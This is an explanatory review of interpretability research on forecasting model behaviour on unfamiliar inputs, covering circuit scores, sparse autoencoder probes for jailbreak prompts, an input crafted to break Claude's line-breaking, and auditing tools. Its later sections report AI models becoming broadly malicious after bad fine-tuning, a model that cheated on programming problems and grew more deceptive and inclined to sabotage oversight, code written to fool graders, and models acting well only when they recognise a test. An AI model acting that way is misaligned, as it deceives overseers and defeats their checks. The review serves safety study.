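The choice of graph kernel makes a large difference. A kernel based on random walks, which counts the paths that two circuits share, gave correlations of 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64 on the three collections. This was hardly better than accuracy on familiar styles, which gave 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62. A third kernel fell in between. Banerjee and colleagues prefer the treelet kernel because it separates circuits of the same class from those of different classes most clearly. They can check this on familiar styles, so the choice is defensible, but the theory doesn't imply that treelets should predict accuracy better than random walks.

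The number of units in each circuit matters less. On PACS, every size the researchers tried from 10 to 164 units at each point gave a correlation of at least 0.79 with accuracy on the new style. They used 30 units for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the sizes that gave the highest correlation. Finding that peak requires labels from the new style, but the circuits' own accuracy levels off at about the same sizes, so a developer could have chosen similar values without those labels.

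Differences in training method are another possible explanation. The classifiers form clusters, with ERM models low in both CAS and accuracy, IRM models high in both, and CORAL and DANN models in between. IRM, CORAL and DANN all encourage a network to process different styles alike, so they may directly make its circuits more similar. A predictor given only the design and training method might therefore do well, as a similar one did on random held-out models in the parentheses study.

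CAS seems to reflect more than the training method. It ranked designs with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 among classifiers trained by the same method, and training choices with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 among classifiers with the same design. A regression could test whether the score still helps prediction once the design, training method and accuracy on familiar inputs are all known.

The researchers tested statistical significance by shuffling the data only 10 times, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if every shuffled result was worse than the real one. The small number of shuffles hardly matters for whether CAS is better than guessing, because a correlation of 0.88 would be overwhelming evidence if the 48 models were independent. But they share four pretrained networks and four training methods, so they provide much less information, which makes it harder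 to be sure of the gap between 0.88 and 0.73.

The source of the accuracies is also unclear. In the main text, the researchers describe training each classifier on three styles and testing it on the fourth, but according to a footnote, the true accuracies come from the online repository of DomainBed, a standard set of tests for this problem. If this means published results rather than just the repository's code, the accuracies may belong to different models from those whose circuits the researchers examined.

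Ranking by circuit stability may help less in choosing a classifier than the correlations suggest. Of the 48 classifiers, the most accurate on PACS cartoons was among the top 5 by CAS, the top 7 by accuracy on familiar styles and the top 18 by thresholded confidence. A developer who tested the top-ranked candidates on labelled cartoons would therefore save two tests by ranking them by CAS instead of accuracy on familiar styles.

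### Circuits on unlabelled pictures from the new source

A developer who has some unlabelled pictures from the new source can examine the circuits a network uses on them. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for vision transformers based on these circuits. One helps to choose a model before deployment, and the other monitors a model already in use.

Both scores start from the effect of each connection in the network. Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, a summary of the paper, defines a connection's weight as the average change in the network's output probabilities when the connection is removed. This needs no labels because it compares the network's outputs before and after the removal. Like de Varda and colleagues, the researchers estimate these effects with a form of attribution patching.

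The score for choosing models, Dependency Depth Bias (DDB), is the natural logarithm of the total weight of deep connections divided by the total weight of shallow ones. Peng and colleagues found that vision transformers that did well on new data tended to rely on their deeper layers. They suggest that shallow layers respond to superficial details of style, while deeper layers represent more abstract properties that stay the same when the style changes. The most successful version of DDB counts only the connections that lead to the output.

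The test covered 72 to 144 vision transformers per task. On PACS, each model was trained on one style and tested on the other three, giving 12 pairs of familiar and new styles. Across these pairs, the rank correlation with accuracy on the new style averaged 0.90 for DDB and 0.88 for accuracy on the familiar style. The supplement to *Inside-Out* shows that DDB had the higher correlation in 10 of the 12 pairs, usually by only a few hundredths.

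Peng and colleagues report a much larger average improvement of 13.4%. That figure covers three datasets and combines two kinds of rank correlation with R², which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. On PACS, R² rose from 0.77 to 0.86 while the rank correlation barely changed. A developer who only wants to pick the best model needs the models ranked correctly, so on PACS the smaller improvement, in rank correlation, is the relevant one.

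Familiar accuracy was a better predictor here than in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, where its correlation on PACS was 0.73. One likely reason is that the transformers varied widely in quality. Average familiar accuracy was 48% for those trained from random weights and 97% for those first trained on a large version of ImageNet. The results of Miller and colleagues suggest that familiar accuracy is a good predictor when models differ this much.

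Accuracy on familiar data can still be a badly misleading way to rank models. In a task on tissue samples from several hospitals, transformers trained from random weights averaged 93% on familiar hospitals and 69% on new ones. Another group, which had first learned to fill in missing parts of images, averaged 91% and 84%. Familiar accuracy therefore ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Here, DDB had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on new hospitals, only slightly above the 0.80 for thresholded confidence.

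The circuits behind these scores are only approximate. The supplement reports how far a circuit's output departs from the full network's, averaged over circuits of all sizes, where 0 is ideal. On ImageNet, the method Peng and colleagues used scored 0.325, compared with 0.732 for random circuits and 0.102 for the best method they tried. Such a predictor apparently doesn't need a very accurate description of the mechanism. DDB reduces the circuit to a single ratio, which brings it closer to the approach in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. That paper argues that reconstructing detailed mechanisms often fails to provide useful warnings, and recommends broad measurements of a network, similar to biomarkers in medicine.

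Banerjee and colleagues include both of Peng and colleagues' scores, CAS and DDB, in their comparison. For vision transformers on PACS, they list rank correlations of 0.91 for CAS, 0.89 for DDB and 0.98 for the monitoring score. On DomainNet, the figures are 0.74, 0.63 and 0.70. But the PACS figures for CAS and DDB match Papernotes' figures for the original study, apart from rounding, so Banerjee and colleagues may have copied them. The original models learned from one style instead of three, which makes the task different. The monitoring score doesn't rank models, so its 0.98 measures something different. A fair comparison would compute all three scores for the same models.

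### Watching one model as its inputs change

The monitoring score, Circuit Shift Score (CSS), measures how much a single model's connection weights change between familiar and new inputs. The version that worked best compares the ranking of the weights, so it rises when important connections become unimportant and others take their place. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also studies how a network's internal decision process changes between training and test images.

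The ratio of deep to shallow connections was useful for choosing between models but didn't work for monitoring. It stayed fairly stable in a given model as the inputs changed, and the patterns that went with high accuracy contradicted one another across datasets. A circuit property that distinguishes good models from bad ones may therefore be little help in predicting when a particular model will fail.

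Peng and colleagues tested CSS with one model per dataset. The table compares how well CSS and the best older method for each dataset ranked the new sets of inputs by the model's accuracy on them. All of these older methods use the model's outputs.

| Dataset | Sets of new inputs | CSS | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Satellite images | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tissue samples | 34 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
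| ImageNet | 27 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The PACS result is the least informative, although it looks best. Its nine sets are random thirds of just three styles, so a score that only put photographs, paintings and cartoons in the right order would do nearly as well as one that ranked all nine sets correctly, and a random guess has a one-in-six chance of getting that order right. On ImageNet, where most of the new sets contain blurred or otherwise damaged pictures, thresholded confidence did as well as CSS and takes much less computation.

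The tissue samples provide the strongest evidence. The 34 sets are separate slides, most of them from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the best output-based method could hardly rank them. A warning would also be useful for medical images, because an expert has to label each sample before anyone can measure accuracy.

The researchers turn the score into a warning by making 39 altered versions of labelled pictures, using changes such as fog, noise and exaggerated edges. They find the CSS level at which accuracy on these pictures falls below an acceptable minimum, and raise an alarm when the CSS of new inputs exceeds it. The alarm needs no labels for the new inputs, but it relies on real changes, such as a different hospital's equipment, affecting circuits and accuracy in much the same way as the artificial ones do.

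## Whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs holds on unfamiliar ones

Most forecasts based on a model's mechanism depend on that mechanism staying the same, unlike the circuit-shift alarm, which goes off when it changes. These forecasts can fail because the model handles the new inputs differently, or because the researchers' description of the mechanism left out something that matters only on those inputs. When several groups tested such descriptions on new inputs, the descriptions usually fitted worse than on familiar ones, and some made the model look more reliable than it was.

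### Simplified copies of a model

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the two or three directions in which they vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, first released in December 2023, tested whether such simplifications stay accurate on new inputs. The researchers simplified only one part of a trained model and counted how often the simplified copy gave the same answer as the original.

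The main task used strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. Small two-layer transformers learned from 200,000 of these strings to predict which type of bracket closes next. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of opening and closing brackets, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The first layer seemed to work out the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to the most recent bracket that was still open.

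The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. One method kept only the main directions in which these vectors vary, and another replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. Both relied on a sample of 1,000 training strings. The third method, one-hot attention, needed no data and gave all the attention to whichever position already had the most.

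With only four directions, the copy agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it differed considerably from the original, which still answered almost perfectly. Anyone relying on the copy would have expected failures that didn't happen. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer detail. If brackets are open at depths 1, 2 and 3, knowing that the right one is at an odd depth rules out only depth 2.

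One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original model on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention and still answered wrongly, because it also gave too much attention to other positions. One-hot attention removed the attention to those other positions, which corrected some of the errors.

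The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character in Java code. Simplified copies agreed with these models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The worst case was an attention head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the code. Reducing its queries and keys from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

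These models were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They suggest some of the gaps might close if the simplification also used data from the new source, but then the forecast would no longer be based on familiar inputs alone. Researchers later investigated the same question for circuits in pretrained networks.

### A circuit that did better than its model

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". According to the published description, the circuit finds all the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left.

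The researchers added the sentence "Mary was happy", so that both names appeared twice and the described procedure would have no name left to choose. In a longer version, Mary appeared three times and John twice, so a circuit that discards the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John". The table shows how strongly the full model and the isolated circuit preferred "Mary", in log odds.

| Prompt | Answer according to the description | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit divided by model |
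|---|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| John twice, Mary twice | none | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| John twice, Mary three times | John | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the longest prompt, the model's odds for "Mary" were about 3 to 1. The description wrongly implied that the model would fail, while the isolated circuit overestimated the odds at about 24 to 1.

The circuit did so well because researchers isolate it by replacing everything outside it with average values. In the original prompts only John's name is repeated, so the circuit's connections for detecting repeats start only from the second "John". When Mary's name is repeated too, the isolated circuit can't detect that repeat, and it suppresses "John" every time. The full model detects both repeats, and they compete.

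When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all 26 original components and all 110 original connections. The only additions were 10 connections for each extra "Mary". These larger circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's preference. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, and this is true of its parts, since the model kept using the same heads.

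But knowing that the model reuses the same heads wasn't enough to predict what it would do with two repeated names. Its behaviour seems to depend partly on one head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model did better when that name was Mary. The published three-step description doesn't mention name order, and the researchers only noticed that it mattered when they studied the new prompts.

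### Circuits with a stability guarantee

A circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the components that don't depend on a few particular examples. To find a circuit for crocodiles, they start with 50 photographs of crocodiles and delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20. They run an existing circuit-finding method on the remaining photographs, and repeat the process 1,000 times with different random deletions. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of runs, after allowing for sampling error.

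The guarantee follows from simple counting. If someone swaps one of the 50 photographs, this can affect only the runs that kept it, which are 40% of the total. Even if a component disappeared from all of those runs, it would still appear in more than 55%, a majority. Two swapped photographs could affect 64% of runs and leave the component in only 31%, so the guarantee covers just one change. In general, with a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, it covers

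r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The paper claims that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" after this many changes, but the proof shows only that the circuit's components still appear in a majority of runs. A component that falls from 96% of runs to 56% meets that condition but drops out of the circuit because it no longer passes the 95% threshold.

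In one language task, the guarantee covers 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The researchers get this figure by deleting each prompt with a probability of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in more than a third of runs. A component can then appear in 95% of runs only if the method selects it even without data, or if the researchers leave out the empty runs, which the proof doesn't account for.

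More importantly, the guarantee covers only changes to the examples used to find the circuit, not new inputs to the network. Anani and colleagues argue that a circuit has to be stable under such changes before anyone can expect it to work elsewhere, and they test experimentally whether it does. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-101, an image classifier, and for GPT-2 small on prompts with added distractions.

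| Test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| New settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Names task, distracting text | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Harder names task, distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% |
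| Which year comes next, distracting text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 80% fewer connections than the ordinary circuits for the task about years. The researchers present the accuracy figures as evidence that certified circuits generalise better, but the figures are very poor forecasts of what the full network will do. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, a forecast based on the certified circuit would overestimate the full network's accuracy by 87 points. The ordinary circuit, which is supposed to be less trustworthy, gives a closer forecast in every row except the last, where all three figures are the same.

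The image results may not even show that the circuits recognise objects well. The researchers test each circuit only on pictures filed under its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Another of their test collections, ImageNet-O, contains objects that belong to none of the network's classes, so no label can be right. The certified circuits still have an "accuracy" of 98% on it, so they apparently often give their own class to pictures of something else.

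The researchers also report each circuit's accuracy at the size that did best on each test, and choosing that size requires labels for the new inputs. With a vision transformer instead of ResNet-101, certification improved the best accuracy by at most about 2 points.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the mechanism stays the same. They searched for circuits again on the shifted pictures and measured how much these overlapped with the circuits found on familiar pictures. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary circuits did, although the results for ImageNet-O varied widely. This suggests that the method finds parts of the network that matter under both conditions, but it doesn't show how accurate the network will be when it uses them.

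One-hot attention, the isolated names circuit and the certified circuits all did better on some unfamiliar inputs than the models they came from. This is probably because researchers usually look for the parts that produce right answers, and isolating those parts removes whatever interferes with them. There is little interference on familiar inputs, so removing it hardly changes the results. But it may cause most of the errors on unfamiliar inputs, and a forecast that leaves it out will be too optimistic.

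### Features learned on one kind of text

Sparse autoencoders are meant to split activations into the concepts that a model uses, which might make them seem better suited to new inputs. If one feature stood for harmful requests, a detector that used only that feature should ignore accidental details of the training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open chat models.

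They trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. The 4,046 training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Some included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Others contained a harmful-looking request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for the words in a request.

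A plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. The best single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes that combined several features did nearly as well as the plain probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than it did on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite.

They also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE had discarded useful information. The table shows the plain probe's AUC-ROC on the original activations and how much it fell when the probe used the reconstruction.

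| | Training prompts | Other familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe, AUC-ROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Fall with the original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fall with an SAE trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on new prompts as on held-out familiar ones. A developer who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept everything relevant.

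The original SAE had learned its features from ordinary text in a chat format, without any of the model's own replies. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap to the plain probe. The refusal feature mentioned earlier, from 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, also depended on its data. It came from chats and failed on web text. That failure is harder to interpret than the probe results, because web text rarely contains requests to a model, and the feature may have failed because there was nothing to refuse. Lee and colleagues warn that an edit to a feature that links gender with profession might likewise stop working where the two no longer go together.

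*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with other methods on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets. But adding them to a collection of other methods didn't consistently improve results, so they seemed to contribute little information of their own.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment didn't really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because the experiment relied on the separate assumption that a detector generalises better if it depends on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would have people interpret the features and decide which ones the detector may use. He and his colleagues had done this for a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, removing the features related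 to gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap between SAEs and plain probes still counts against SAEs. The gap might mean that the SAE failed to learn the concept or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

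Marks also argued that a plain probe shouldn't count as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds. On that view, the method that did best in the experiment wasn't interpretability. The result still supports using activations, because the probe transferred well to jailbreaks it wasn't trained on. However, the probe was meant to label harmful prompts whether or not the model refused them, so it wasn't predicting the model's behaviour. The experiment also didn't compare the probe with an output-based method, such as asking a model whether the request was harmful.

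SAEs did help prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks scored highly, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, which probably helped the plain probe generalise. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws too.

### An illusion built from a mechanism

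In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used what they learned about a mechanism to construct an input to make the model fail. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a list of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, which doesn't directly show how long a line is. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. On test passages with widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

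The researchers first tried patching and probing, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and found ten that each respond to a certain range of positions in the line. Together these features trace a curve, a little like a helix, and the model's activations move along it as the line gets longer. Certain attention heads compare the position on the curve with the line width to detect that the end of the line is near.

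Two experiments supported this account. Removing the few directions that contain the curve greatly affected line-break predictions but hardly affected others. Replacing the part of the activations that encodes one count with the part that encodes another changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for strings of characters that would draw the relevant heads' attention away from where it belonged, which they call visual illusions by analogy with pictures that mislead human sight. Inserting "@@" into a passage, for instance, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Two extra characters should have made little difference to a model that was counting correctly, and if the next word already didn't fit, they would only have left less room for it.

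A failure predicted in this way is strong evidence for the account because the failure would be unlikely if the account were wrong. Suppose a random pair of characters disrupts the line break 5% of the time, and a pair chosen using a correct account of the mechanism does so 80% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the account is correct by 16, so even odds become 16 to 1. Correctly predicting that the model will cope with a small change is much weaker evidence. Models cope with most small changes, so the prediction would probably come true even if the account were wrong.

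The revealing strings in the parentheses study were easy to guess from the task, but someone who knew only that a model was breaking lines would have no reason to try "@@". The idea of diverting particular attention heads came from studying those heads.

However, the strength of this evidence depends on how many strings the researchers tried. If each random pair has a 5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A fair count would include the predictions that failed and the model's errors that nobody predicted, since an account might explain one illusion but miss most of the ways line breaking goes wrong.

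The account may also not hold far beyond the lines researchers developed it on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a language model's activations as it counted characters. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts between 20 and 150, but 18% when the range went up to 300. Other models may also differ, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

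Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may be hard to apply to concepts less definite than a count. They suspect the mechanism was unusually clear because the model does this task so well. A tendency to deceive users, for example, would be much harder to describe as a position on a curve.

The illusion also doesn't show that studying the mechanism was the easiest way to find the failure. An ordinary keyboard has 94 visible characters, which make 8,836 possible pairs, so someone who thought of inserting pairs could have tried them all on a few passages and looked only at the model's outputs.

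## Tests on large chat models

Gurnee and colleagues could predict a line-breaking failure only after a long study of one mechanism. Developers of chat models often have to explain odd behaviour much faster, and to do so they use tools that translate activations into words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such tools help predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt. The researchers are from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' abilities and risks.

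### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

In one of their cases, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first value and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies. The parameter names seem to have misled it. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made the error in only 1 of 30 replies, while the names upper and lower led to errors in 57%. Even with a comment in the code explaining what the two values do, Gemma was wrong in 73% of replies.

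An automated pipeline called CHIVE found both the mistake and its cause. The model under study writes 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question to identify it. Claude then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes, and the model under study writes 30 new replies to each version. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

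Karvonen and colleagues based the scoring on the measured changes in behaviour, because the explanations may still be wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15. The false items are plausible because they involve edits that the investigating model chose to test. For example, showing Gemma the function without the rest of the program only raised the error rate from 87% to 93%.

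### Predictions with and without the tools

The predictor in the main experiments was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at each chosen token.
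- The sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a short description of each.

The table gives the AUC-ROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats of the experiment with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
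| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. When the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens, Opus's score with a tool stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its score without one. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also held when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out for having vague causes or edits that changed several things at once.

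### Why the tools didn't help

Opus did take the tools' output into account, and sometimes this helped. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending it if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that only encode it. Opus therefore lowered its probability that the edit would change the recommendation from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma still recommended MiniLM after the edit.

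In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and replacing the default stopped the behaviour. Opus had leaned towards the right answer without the autoencoder's descriptions. With them, it concluded that the default didn't matter, because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

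The tools' output almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but it rarely linked them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only 3 for which the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Looser supporting clues were somewhat informative, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. However, adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised its AUC-ROC by only 0.001. Most of the clues repeated what Opus could already read in the conversation.

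The descriptions also made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The causal link may simply not be present in the activations, in which case researchers would have to look for it in the weights or in circuits. It may also be there without current tools bringing it out. A reader of the study's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested that many of the behaviours merely reproduce correlations in the training data. Qwen3-8B, for instance, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* when that show came first, but did so in only 4 of 30 replies when it came last. If lists of shows in the training data tend to start with the best one, there may be little reasoning for a tool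 to detect. (The reasoning Qwen wrote out credited the show's fame.)

### Auditing games

All three tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to keep a secret and measure whether a tool helps an auditor discover it. In one game the secret was a word. Auditors could often find it by listing the concepts active at the start of the model's reply and picking out those that didn't appear in the conversation.

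Karvonen and colleagues think this works because narrow training leaves something unusual in the activations. The causes in their own study were ordinary parts of the prompt, so there was nothing unusual to find. If they are right, success in an auditing game is good evidence that a tool can find what training planted, but weak evidence that it can explain how a model reacts to an ordinary prompt.

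Supporters of the tools could reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen's team described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The team knew the causes when writing the descriptions and might have given unintended hints. Still, the result suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

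### How far the result reaches

CHIVE's edited prompts are new inputs, but they aren't necessarily out of distribution. A program with parameters called a and b is as ordinary as one with max and min. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools would help when a model is given a new language or an unusual format.

The results of Karvonen and colleagues are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used causal variables confirmed by intervention, whereas Opus had only descriptions of what was active. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would be the experiment itself, and patching the activations would come close to it. Their predictors also had to forecast the effect of an edit from the original conversation alone, which counterfactual simulation doesn't attempt.

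In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss its relevance to Anthropic's system cards. The behaviours in their test were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be represented more clearly in the activations. They also often include claims about what a model believed, for example that it considered a way around its permissions legitimate. Such a claim can be useful even if it predicts nothing, but it is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it considered the method illegitimate. The tools failed to help with that kind of prediction. The researchers advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive evidence, and add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from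 the conversation alone.

A commenter on the forum version, apparently Sam Marks, who supervised the study, counts the result as evidence against the tools. The commenter also argues that they should be most valuable where behavioural tests are hardest to build. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Checking this from outputs would require a realistic-looking scenario in which the model could kill someone. In such cases it is sensible to hope that the tools have an advantage, but it is also very hard to find out whether they are right.

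### Models trained to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to predict their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own replies, the model had to say whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour. On held-out claims, both models improved greatly and came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC-ROC. The same was true for conversations from a very different source, in which an automated auditor leads the model through scenarios designed to test its conduct.

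The training also made the models better at predicting whether they would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion on which answer is correct. None of the training claims came from questions with hints.

This might suggest that the models had learned to predict their behaviour from their own internals. To test that, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The improvement therefore seems to come from thousands of examples of how the model behaves, which another model could learn from equally well. Earlier studies with hints had disagreed about whether models can use their internals in this way, and the researchers suggest that the ability might appear with more training.

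Training models to explain themselves in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong models, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

### A warning sign for broad misbehaviour

Internal signals have done better at predicting the effects of bad training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause and found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

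The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations improved that model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than Opus had in the CHIVE study, because the researchers tested the feature's effect instead of only reading its description.

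An increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the set the researchers examined. To see how early the increase appeared, they trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad examples.

| Bad training data | Share at which the feature had clearly increased | Share at which behavioural tests showed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
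| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5%, the behavioural score was still zero. A developer monitoring the feature would have had reason to inspect the training data long before the tests showed any sign of a problem.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data misbehaved on any input. The feature predicted what would happen with more bad data, which is different from predicting what the same model would do in unfamiliar situations. The increase might also be harmless at that level, and a developer would need to know how often harmless training causes a similar increase.

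The behavioural test was also fairly crude. It used 44 prompts, and a grader classified each reply as misaligned or not. A model could score zero while its probability of giving a bad reply was small but growing. Measuring that probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did for dangerous queries, might have revealed the problem sooner. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual single misalignment rate depends on the choice of grader, threshold and prompts, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

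Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to forecasting one model's behaviour. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other behavioural tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature therefore pointed to misconduct that the main test missed, but the other tests were what confirmed it.

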